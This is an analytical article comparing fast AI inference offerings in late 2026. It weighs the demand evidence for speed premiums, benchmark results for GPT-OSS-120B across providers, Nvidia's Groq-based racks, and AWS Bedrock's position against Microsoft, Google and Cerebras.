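Most of the evidence for demand comes from companies that sell speed. In March, Burke pointed out that Anthropic could charge six times as much for about twice the speed and still not meet demand, and called this direct evidence that companies will pay substantially for faster answers. This was a good argument in March, but it is weaker now that Anthropic has cut the premium by two thirds on later models, which could reflect lower costs, competition, or disappointing sales at the old price. Anthropic may also have run short because it had set aside very little capacity for the faster service.

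The sellers' later behavior is more encouraging for AWS and Cerebras. Anthropic has extended fast mode to Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, and OpenAI sells Ultrafast on four models. Neither company would likely keep giving scarce hardware to a service that few customers bought. Both also require business account administrators to approve the fastest settings before employees can use them, which suggests they expect employees to choose speed freely when their employer pays.

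Few customers have given their own accounts. John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants at the trading firm Jane Street, called the increase in speed from Cerebras "impressive" and said it let developers work in a more focused way. OpenAI published that remark in its own announcement and presumably would have left out criticism. Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI who does not pay for the service, told Cerebras that tasks which used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can turn to something else, which makes him "way more productive". His description suggests that the benefit might come from fewer interruptions as well as less waiting. A programmer who leaves a task for two minutes may need several more to get back into it, so the hourly prices calculated above could understate what speed is worth.

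Neither remark measures output. Cerebras's tests on GDPval show that the model finished sooner, but they don't measure how much more work a person got done in a day. A company could find out by giving the fast service to a randomly chosen half of its programmers and comparing how much each group completes.

Sales figures have a similar weakness. Third-quarter revenue from Cerebras's cloud and other services was 265 percent higher than a year earlier, 24/7 Wall St. reported, but much of the growth came from OpenAI's long-term order. That part of the growth shows only that OpenAI expects its users to want speed, and it would be the same for a while even if they didn't.

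Talpade argues more broadly that operators should use their limited electricity for tokens that sell at a premium, citing Goldman Sachs forecasts that demand for AI inference will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030 while data center capacity grows only 2.2-fold. But the demand forecast covers all inference, fast or slow. If electricity is that scarce, many customers may care more about getting enough tokens at a price they can afford, and an operator could earn more by serving many users at once at slower speeds.

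Bedrock could provide better evidence than any of this because its customers include many kinds of business. Burke suggested watching how many of them move from the standard service to the premium tier.

### Why the premium might shrink

Standard prices are falling quickly. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, and Luna, the smallest model in that series, by 80 percent, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. GPT-6.1 Sol later arrived at $2 and $10. Lower standard prices make it easier for customers to accept paying six times as much for speed, but sellers also earn less from that premium, while their hardware costs as much as before.

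Smaller models are a substitute for faster hardware. In July, OpenAI guaranteed its enterprise customers more than 80 tokens per second on GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode and more than 100 on Luna. Luna cost $2.40 per million output tokens in that mode, one twenty-fifth of the price of Sol. A company with simple work, such as sorting customers' messages, would choose Luna for its much lower price and slightly higher guaranteed speed. Fast hardware is worth its price mainly when the small model gives worse answers and someone is waiting for a good one.

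The March deal covers open models and Amazon's own. Customers often choose such models to save money, so they may resist paying more for speed. But AWS has plenty of room to charge a premium to customers who find Ergo good enough to use instead of a leading closed model. If Turbo cost six times as much as standard Ergo, its output would be $18 per million tokens, less than half the price of GPT-6.2 Astra at standard speed.

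The most serious threat to demand for faster answers is the habit of running many agents at once. Suppose a programmer has ten independent tasks, each like the 40-call session above. Ten standard agents working in parallel finish in 520 seconds and cost $16.50 in total, while one Ultrafast agent doing the tasks in turn takes 1,700 seconds and costs $99. The standard agents take less than a third of the time and cost a sixth as much.

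Cerebras accepts part of this and expects researchers and engineers to keep using the standard service for routine tasks that can run in parallel, and to use Ultrafast for the few problems that need their full attention. The programmer in the example also has to check ten finished pieces of work that arrive at about the same time, and switching between them takes effort. With a fast agent, the programmer could stay with one problem until it was solved. The premium therefore depends on how often people need to check an agent's work before it can continue. If agents become reliable enough to run for hours without help, fewer users will be waiting for the next answer.

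## Where AWS stands against its rivals in fast inference

In December 2026, a company can buy very fast inference from Cerebras's own cloud, OpenAI or smaller specialists, but AWS cannot yet promise it at scale. AWS's fastest system is in limited preview, its joint system with Cerebras is due in early 2027, and its ordinary Bedrock service ranked near the bottom of the best independent comparison.

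### One open model at fifteen providers

Providers usually advertise their speed on different models, which makes the numbers hard to compare. Speeds on GPT-OSS-120B are easier to compare because OpenAI published its weights and many companies serve it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and the services that sell them, compared 15 of these companies in late October 2026 in *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

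The time per task in the table is how long a service takes to generate all of the model's output for an average task in the firm's standard tests. The wait for the first answer token includes the time the model spends reasoning before it answers. Accuracy is relative to a reference copy of the model, which counts as 100 percent.

| Provider | Minutes per task | Seconds to first answer token | Accuracy | Failed requests | Cost per task |
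|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | 2.2 | 92% | 0.7% | $0.76 |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | 6.1 | 99% | 2.2% | $0.49 |
| Groq | 3.7 | 5.2 | 90% | 4.7% | $0.32 |
| Microsoft Azure | 3.8 | 10.5 | 97% | 0.8% | $0.35 |
| Crusoe | 4.9 | 8.8 | 100% | 0.0% | $0.12 |
| Nebius | 5.9 | 9.4 | 102% | 7.8% | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 6.3 | 8.4 | 78% | 0.0% | $0.21 |
| CoreWeave | 11.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 11.9% | $0.07 |
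| Amazon Bedrock | 11.2 | 18.5 | 104% | 3.4% | $0.35 |

Bedrock ranked thirteenth for time per task. It took 12 times as long as Cerebras and about three times as long as Azure, which cost the same.

In an undated comparison by Artificial Analysis, Cerebras ran the same model at 1,647 output tokens per second, SambaNova at 701 and Groq at 473. At that speed, Cerebras would write about 89,000 tokens in 0.9 minutes. Bedrock would have to average about 130 tokens per second to write the same amount in 11.2 minutes, compared with about 390 for Azure and 235 for Google. The true averages are probably a little lower, because Cerebras spent part of its 0.9 minutes waiting for answers to start.

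AWS's chips can run faster than that. Ergo exceeds 400 tokens per second on Trainium3, even though it uses 55 billion parameters per token, compared with about 5 billion for GPT-OSS-120B. AWS may be serving many customers on each machine to keep its costs down, or using older hardware. Azure reached its speed before Microsoft's agreement with Cerebras could have contributed much, so AWS could probably close part of the gap without a special decode chip.

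The October results also help answer whether AWS had started serving open models on Cerebras hardware, which the companies' statements left open. GPT-OSS-120B would be an obvious first choice because Cerebras already runs it in production, but the Bedrock version that Artificial Analysis tested was far too slow to be running on Cerebras's wafers. AWS could still be offering a separate, faster version to selected customers.

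If AWS could match Cerebras's own service, Bedrock would go from thirteenth place to first. Cerebras charged a little over twice as much per task as Bedrock for 12 times the speed, a better bargain than most of the fast tiers OpenAI and Anthropic sell. But Cerebras scored 8 points below the reference on a combined accuracy measure covering tool use, difficult questions and long documents, while Bedrock scored slightly above it. Differences of a few points may be chance, but a customer should test a fast service on its own work before switching.

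Cerebras's lead over the next-fastest provider is smaller than its lead over Bedrock. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists these speeds with the model set to reason less: Cerebras at 1,652 tokens per second, Eigen AI at 681 and Fireworks at 615. Fireworks, which built its business on GPUs, was faster than Groq, whose chips keep the model in SRAM. For a model of this size, good software on GPUs can evidently deliver more than a third of Cerebras's speed.

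### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, for about $20 billion according to IEEE ComSoc, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other Groq employees. Groq remained a separate company and kept its cloud service.

The first product, a rack called Groq 3 LPX, appeared on March 16, 2026, three days after AWS and Cerebras announced their deal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Nvidia was then aiming for up to 1,500 tokens per second for communication between agents. The rack holds 256 Groq chips, each with 500 megabytes of SRAM and 150 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to daily.dev. In total, the rack has 128 GB of SRAM, almost three times as much as a Cerebras wafer, and about 38,000 TB/s of bandwidth, nearly twice as much. But a full rack of Groq chips would cost about as much as five Cerebras systems on SemiAnalysis's estimates, so comparing it with a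 single wafer favors Nvidia.

AWS's designs run all of decode on the second chip, but Nvidia splits each layer's decode work between two kinds of chip. Its Vera Rubin GPUs process the prompt and compute attention during decode, while the Groq chips compute the feed-forward part.

The KV cache stays in the GPU's HBM, and the feed-forward weights go into the faster SRAM. Those weights make up 669 billion of the 685 billion parameters in DeepSeek R1, an open model, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). At four bits each they take up about 335 GB, so even this arrangement needs three Groq racks for one copy of the model.

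Long conversations therefore don't use up the SRAM, but a model with 40 layers makes 40 round trips between the two kinds of chip for every token. At 1,500 tokens per second, each layer has about 17 microseconds for its round trip and calculation. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of 5 microseconds per crossing, a CS-3 used in the same way would spend 10 of those 17 microseconds on its network. Nvidia can also use the Groq chips to run the small model in speculative decoding.

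By August 24 the system was in full production, and NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had reached 3,400 tokens per second in an Artificial Analysis test of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with 100,000 tokens of context. That is the most impressive published speed for a long prompt, and it is good evidence that keeping the cache in HBM works. But we cannot tell from this result whether the system is faster than Cerebras's, because it comes from a test of new hardware, while the Cerebras results are for a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, on a public service that other customers could use at the same time.

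Customers could not yet get LPX speeds from a cloud when Nvidia made that announcement. Nebius, an AI cloud company, planned to be the first to offer them, through its Token Factory service. Groq planned to follow in its own cloud, using systems built with Dell. Other Nvidia partners were using different parts of the new platform, with CoreWeave using the networking and SpaceXAI the general-purpose processors, according to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*.

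AWS ordered Groq chips from Nvidia in March, but Nvidia did not name AWS among the early adopters in August, so AWS may get them after smaller rivals. Nvidia has also hedged, since its December partnership with Cerebras gives it a second fast system to sell alongside its own.

### Google and Microsoft

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, are the closest equivalent to Trainium. Ironwood, the seventh generation, keeps models in HBM. According to 3DTested, each chip has 192 GB of memory and can perform 4.6 quadrillion operations per second, and Google connects up to 9,216 of them in one group. A Trainium3 chip has three quarters of the memory and a little over half the computing speed.

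Google's large groups of chips help with very large models and with serving many users at once, but they do much less for one user's speed, because chips that share a layer have to wait for each other's results. With a memory bandwidth of about 7.4 TB/s, one Ironwood chip can generate at most about 105 tokens per second on the 70 GB model from the earlier examples, compared with 70 for Trainium3. Both chips are far slower than a Cerebras wafer.

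Google's main strength is that it makes both the chip and a leading closed model, Gemini. It can adapt each to the other, as Amazon did with Ergo and Trainium3SR, but more customers want Gemini. On GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Vertex service was faster and cheaper than Bedrock and had no failed requests. But its accuracy was 78 percent of the reference, the lowest of all 15 providers.

Microsoft introduced its own inference chip, Maia 200, in January 2026. It has 216 GB of HBM with 7 TB/s of bandwidth, so its limit on the same 70 GB model would be 100 tokens per second. Microsoft has turned to Cerebras for much higher speeds, under the agreement that became public in November.

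Microsoft has not said where customers will be able to use the wafers. Five days after the news of the agreement, Talpade, writing for Cerebras, named Microsoft's Copilot among the applications that need highly interactive inference, which hints that the wafers may serve Copilot. If Microsoft uses its first machines to make Copilot faster, Azure's customers may not be able to use them directly, and Bedrock could still be the first service from a very large cloud company to sell developers fast inference on Cerebras's hardware.

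The table shows the fastest services from each kind of seller. Speeds marked "October test" are the estimates above.

| Seller | Hardware | Models | Tokens per second for one user | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Trainium3 | Ergo | Over 400, by AWS's count | Available |
| AWS | Trainium3SR | Ergo | Up to 2,200, by AWS's count | Limited preview |
| AWS | Trainium3 or another Trainium, with Cerebras | Open models and Nova planned | None published | Expected in early 2027 |
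| Microsoft | Not disclosed | GPT-OSS-120B, among others | About 390, October test | Available |
| Microsoft | Cerebras | Not disclosed | None published | First revenue expected in early 2027 |
| Google | Not disclosed | GPT-OSS-120B, among others | About 235, October test | Available |
| Nebius | Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX | Open models | 3,400 on Gemma 4 31B, in Nvidia's announcement | Announced |
| Groq | Its own SRAM chips | Open models | 473 on GPT-OSS-120B | Available |
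| SambaNova | Its own chips | Open models | 701 on GPT-OSS-120B | Available |
| Cerebras | CS-3 | Open models | 1,647 on GPT-OSS-120B | Available |
| OpenAI | Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs | GPT-6 Astra (Ultrafast) | About 270, estimated | Available |

AWS is the only one of the three largest cloud companies to have shown customers its own SRAM-based decode system, and it also has access to two outside designs. If all three designs arrive in quantity, AWS will have the widest choice of fast hardware of any cloud. So far, customers can use only the slowest of AWS's entries in the table without an invitation.

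### Bedrock's rebuilding

Bedrock's first problem was reliability and capacity rather than speed. In early 2025, customers repeatedly got error messages and sometimes waited weeks for computing capacity, according to The Information's *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft*. Customers with these problems have little interest in a premium tier because they can't rely on the standard one.

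AWS replaced much of Bedrock's underlying system with a new inference engine called Mantle, which it describes in *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Mantle automatically manages capacity in unified pools. When capacity is split into separate pools, one customer's requests can fail while machines in another pool sit idle, so sharing it lets AWS set higher default usage quotas for each customer. Mantle also lets AWS add new models faster, and it accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so developers can move existing programs to Bedrock with few changes.

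These features should also help AWS introduce fast hardware. A customer calls a model without choosing a machine, so the engine could send an urgent request to a Cerebras wafer and a routine one to Trainium. Mantle already has quality-of-service controls, but AWS has not described how they would work with Cerebras.

In the October test, the rebuilt Bedrock service was still less reliable than its largest rivals. Artificial Analysis found that 3.4 percent of requests to Bedrock failed, counting errors, rate limits and timeouts, compared with 0.8 percent at Azure and none at Google. Failures matter more for agents because they make many calls in a row. If failures are independent, an agent that makes 40 calls has a 75 percent chance of at least one failure on Bedrock and a 27 percent chance on Azure. The agent can usually retry, but each retry adds a delay that customers paying for speed will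 notice. The test covered only one model, and Bedrock may do better with the models that bring in most of its revenue.

### OpenAI's models beside Anthropic's

Bedrock's range of models improved a great deal after the March Cerebras deal. For years Azure had been the only large cloud to sell OpenAI's closed models, but on April 28, 2026, AWS opened a limited preview of them on Bedrock. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the Codex programming tool followed in June, and then the GPT-5.6 family became generally available, according to Amazon.

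GPT-6 Astra became generally available on Bedrock in September. By the end of October, Bedrock also offered GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026). At its December conference, AWS added GPT-6 Cyber, a security model for eligible customers.

OpenAI (2026) announced on December 1 that its models have grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. Fast growth is easy when starting from zero, so the ranking alone means little. AWS charges the same rates as OpenAI, so customers save nothing on the list price by choosing Bedrock, but the spending counts toward their existing commitments to AWS and they can keep their existing security controls. Customers evidently value these things enough to buy the same models through AWS.

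Anthropic's Claude gives AWS a similar advantage with businesses that handle sensitive data. Companies in regulated industries can now run Claude on AWS AI Factories, which are AWS systems installed in the customer's own data center, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). They can also build agents that stay within their AWS environment. A specialist such as Cerebras or Groq would find it hard to offer a bank this combination of a leading closed model, local hardware and familiar controls.

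AWS and Azure both sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Google sells Claude alongside Gemini. Because Bedrock offers both companies' models, few of its customers need to leave to get a leading model, though they may have to for fast inference.

### Which models run on AWS's fast hardware?

No leading closed model had been publicly announced for AWS's fastest hardware by early December. The table shows whether a model is available on Bedrock separately from whether it runs on Cerebras or Trainium3SR.

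| Model | On Bedrock | On Cerebras or Trainium3SR at AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Available | Not announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | Available since September | Not announced |
| GPT-5.6 family, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | Available | Not announced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | For eligible customers | Not announced |
| Amazon Nova | Available | Promised on Cerebras for 2026, no confirmed launch |
| GPT-OSS-120B and other open models | Available | Cerebras service promised for 2026, no confirmed launch |
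| Ergo | Available on Trainium3 | Trainium3SR, in limited preview |

Claude may be the easiest leading closed model to bring to Trainium3SR. Anthropic already runs it partly on Trainium3, which handles prefill in the new system, and AWS says one set of software tools covers both Trainium3 and the new decode chip. Anthropic's engineers would still have to adapt Claude to the decode chip, and AWS would need enough of those chips to serve such a heavily used model. For now, Bedrock customers cannot use Anthropic's own fast mode, which the company sells directly.

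GPT-6 Astra is available from both OpenAI and AWS, but not necessarily at the same speeds. OpenAI's Ultrafast version runs on Nvidia GPUs at up to eight times the speed of its standard version. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) credits Astra's performance on Bedrock to the service's own inference engine and does not mention Ultrafast. Programmers can set Codex to use Astra through Bedrock, but they should not expect OpenAI's fastest service.

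The smaller GPT models are a better prospect for the Cerebras machines. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on wafers at 750 tokens per second in August, so engineers have already solved most of the technical problems for a model of that kind. AWS would need OpenAI's consent and enough wafers to do the same on Bedrock, and the first leased batch may be too small. OpenAI has a reason to keep its fastest versions for its own service, where it can charge several times the standard price without sharing the revenue with AWS.

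The remaining option, Ergo, is a capable open model, but in Amazon's own tests it scored well below Claude Opus 5.5 on everyday software work and on very long tasks. A developer is better off waiting two minutes for a correct change than getting a faulty one in twenty seconds and having to repair it. Speed on Ergo is still valuable for work it does well, such as routine edits that a program can check. But AWS's fast hardware currently offers nothing to a company that has chosen Claude or GPT-6 for the quality of its answers.

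This is a more serious weakness than Bedrock's place in the October test. AWS can improve its speed on open models by reassigning machines it already has, but it cannot move a closed model to new hardware unless the company that makes the model cooperates.

### Does AWS need an exclusive advantage?

In March, AWS and Cerebras promised to deliver "the fastest AI inference solutions available" in the coming months, exclusively through Bedrock. By December, buyers could no longer reasonably expect AWS to be the only large cloud with Cerebras's speed. Microsoft had signed its own agreement with Cerebras, and Oracle had announced on October 28 that it would bring Cerebras inference to its cloud, including the clusters it reserves for single customers (ServerNews, *В Oracle Cloud Infrastructure появятся ускорители Cerebras*, 2026).

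The delay has made AWS's loss of exclusivity worse. If the joint system had launched in the spring, AWS would have had perhaps nine months or more to win customers before another large cloud could offer the same hardware. The system is now expected to launch in the first quarter of 2027, at about the same time as Microsoft's first Cerebras machines and not long before Oracle's.

Nvidia's partnership with Cerebras could also erode AWS's technical advantage. The two companies are exploring NVLink Fusion and a shared rack design. If they succeed, a Cerebras wafer could exchange data with Nvidia's GPUs faster than it can with today's Trainium chips over EFA. Later Trainium chips will have NVLink Fusion too, so AWS might eventually benefit, but Nvidia's own products would probably come first.

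People who think integration matters more can answer that almost nobody who calls a cloud service is buying a chip. A hospital with its records on AWS wants a fast model that can read them under the controls it has already approved. It gains little from Oracle renting out the same wafer, because moving the records would cost far more than a faster answer is worth. The growth of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, at the same price OpenAI charges, supports this argument better than any statement about Cerebras does.

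AWS customers can already buy fast inference on Cerebras's wafer-scale chips through AWS Marketplace, where *Cerebras Fast Inference Cloud* offers open models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS. For customers who want only speed, the Bedrock version would add nothing, but it keeps data inside AWS's network. If many customers prefer to wait for Bedrock for that reason, then integration is worth a good deal. AWS could test this by comparing sales of the two services once both are open, though it has not published any figures for the Marketplace service.

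The argument for integration is persuasive about customers who already depend on AWS, but it is a weaker reason to expect AWS to gain on its rivals, because Microsoft and Google have customers who are just as reluctant to move. Cerebras's machines will mostly help AWS keep users who would otherwise send their urgent requests elsewhere. To attract new users, AWS needs something the other large clouds don't have, which is no longer true of Cerebras's wafers. A version of Claude on Trainium3SR might attract them, since Amazon controls the supply of that chip and Anthropic already builds its software for Trainium.
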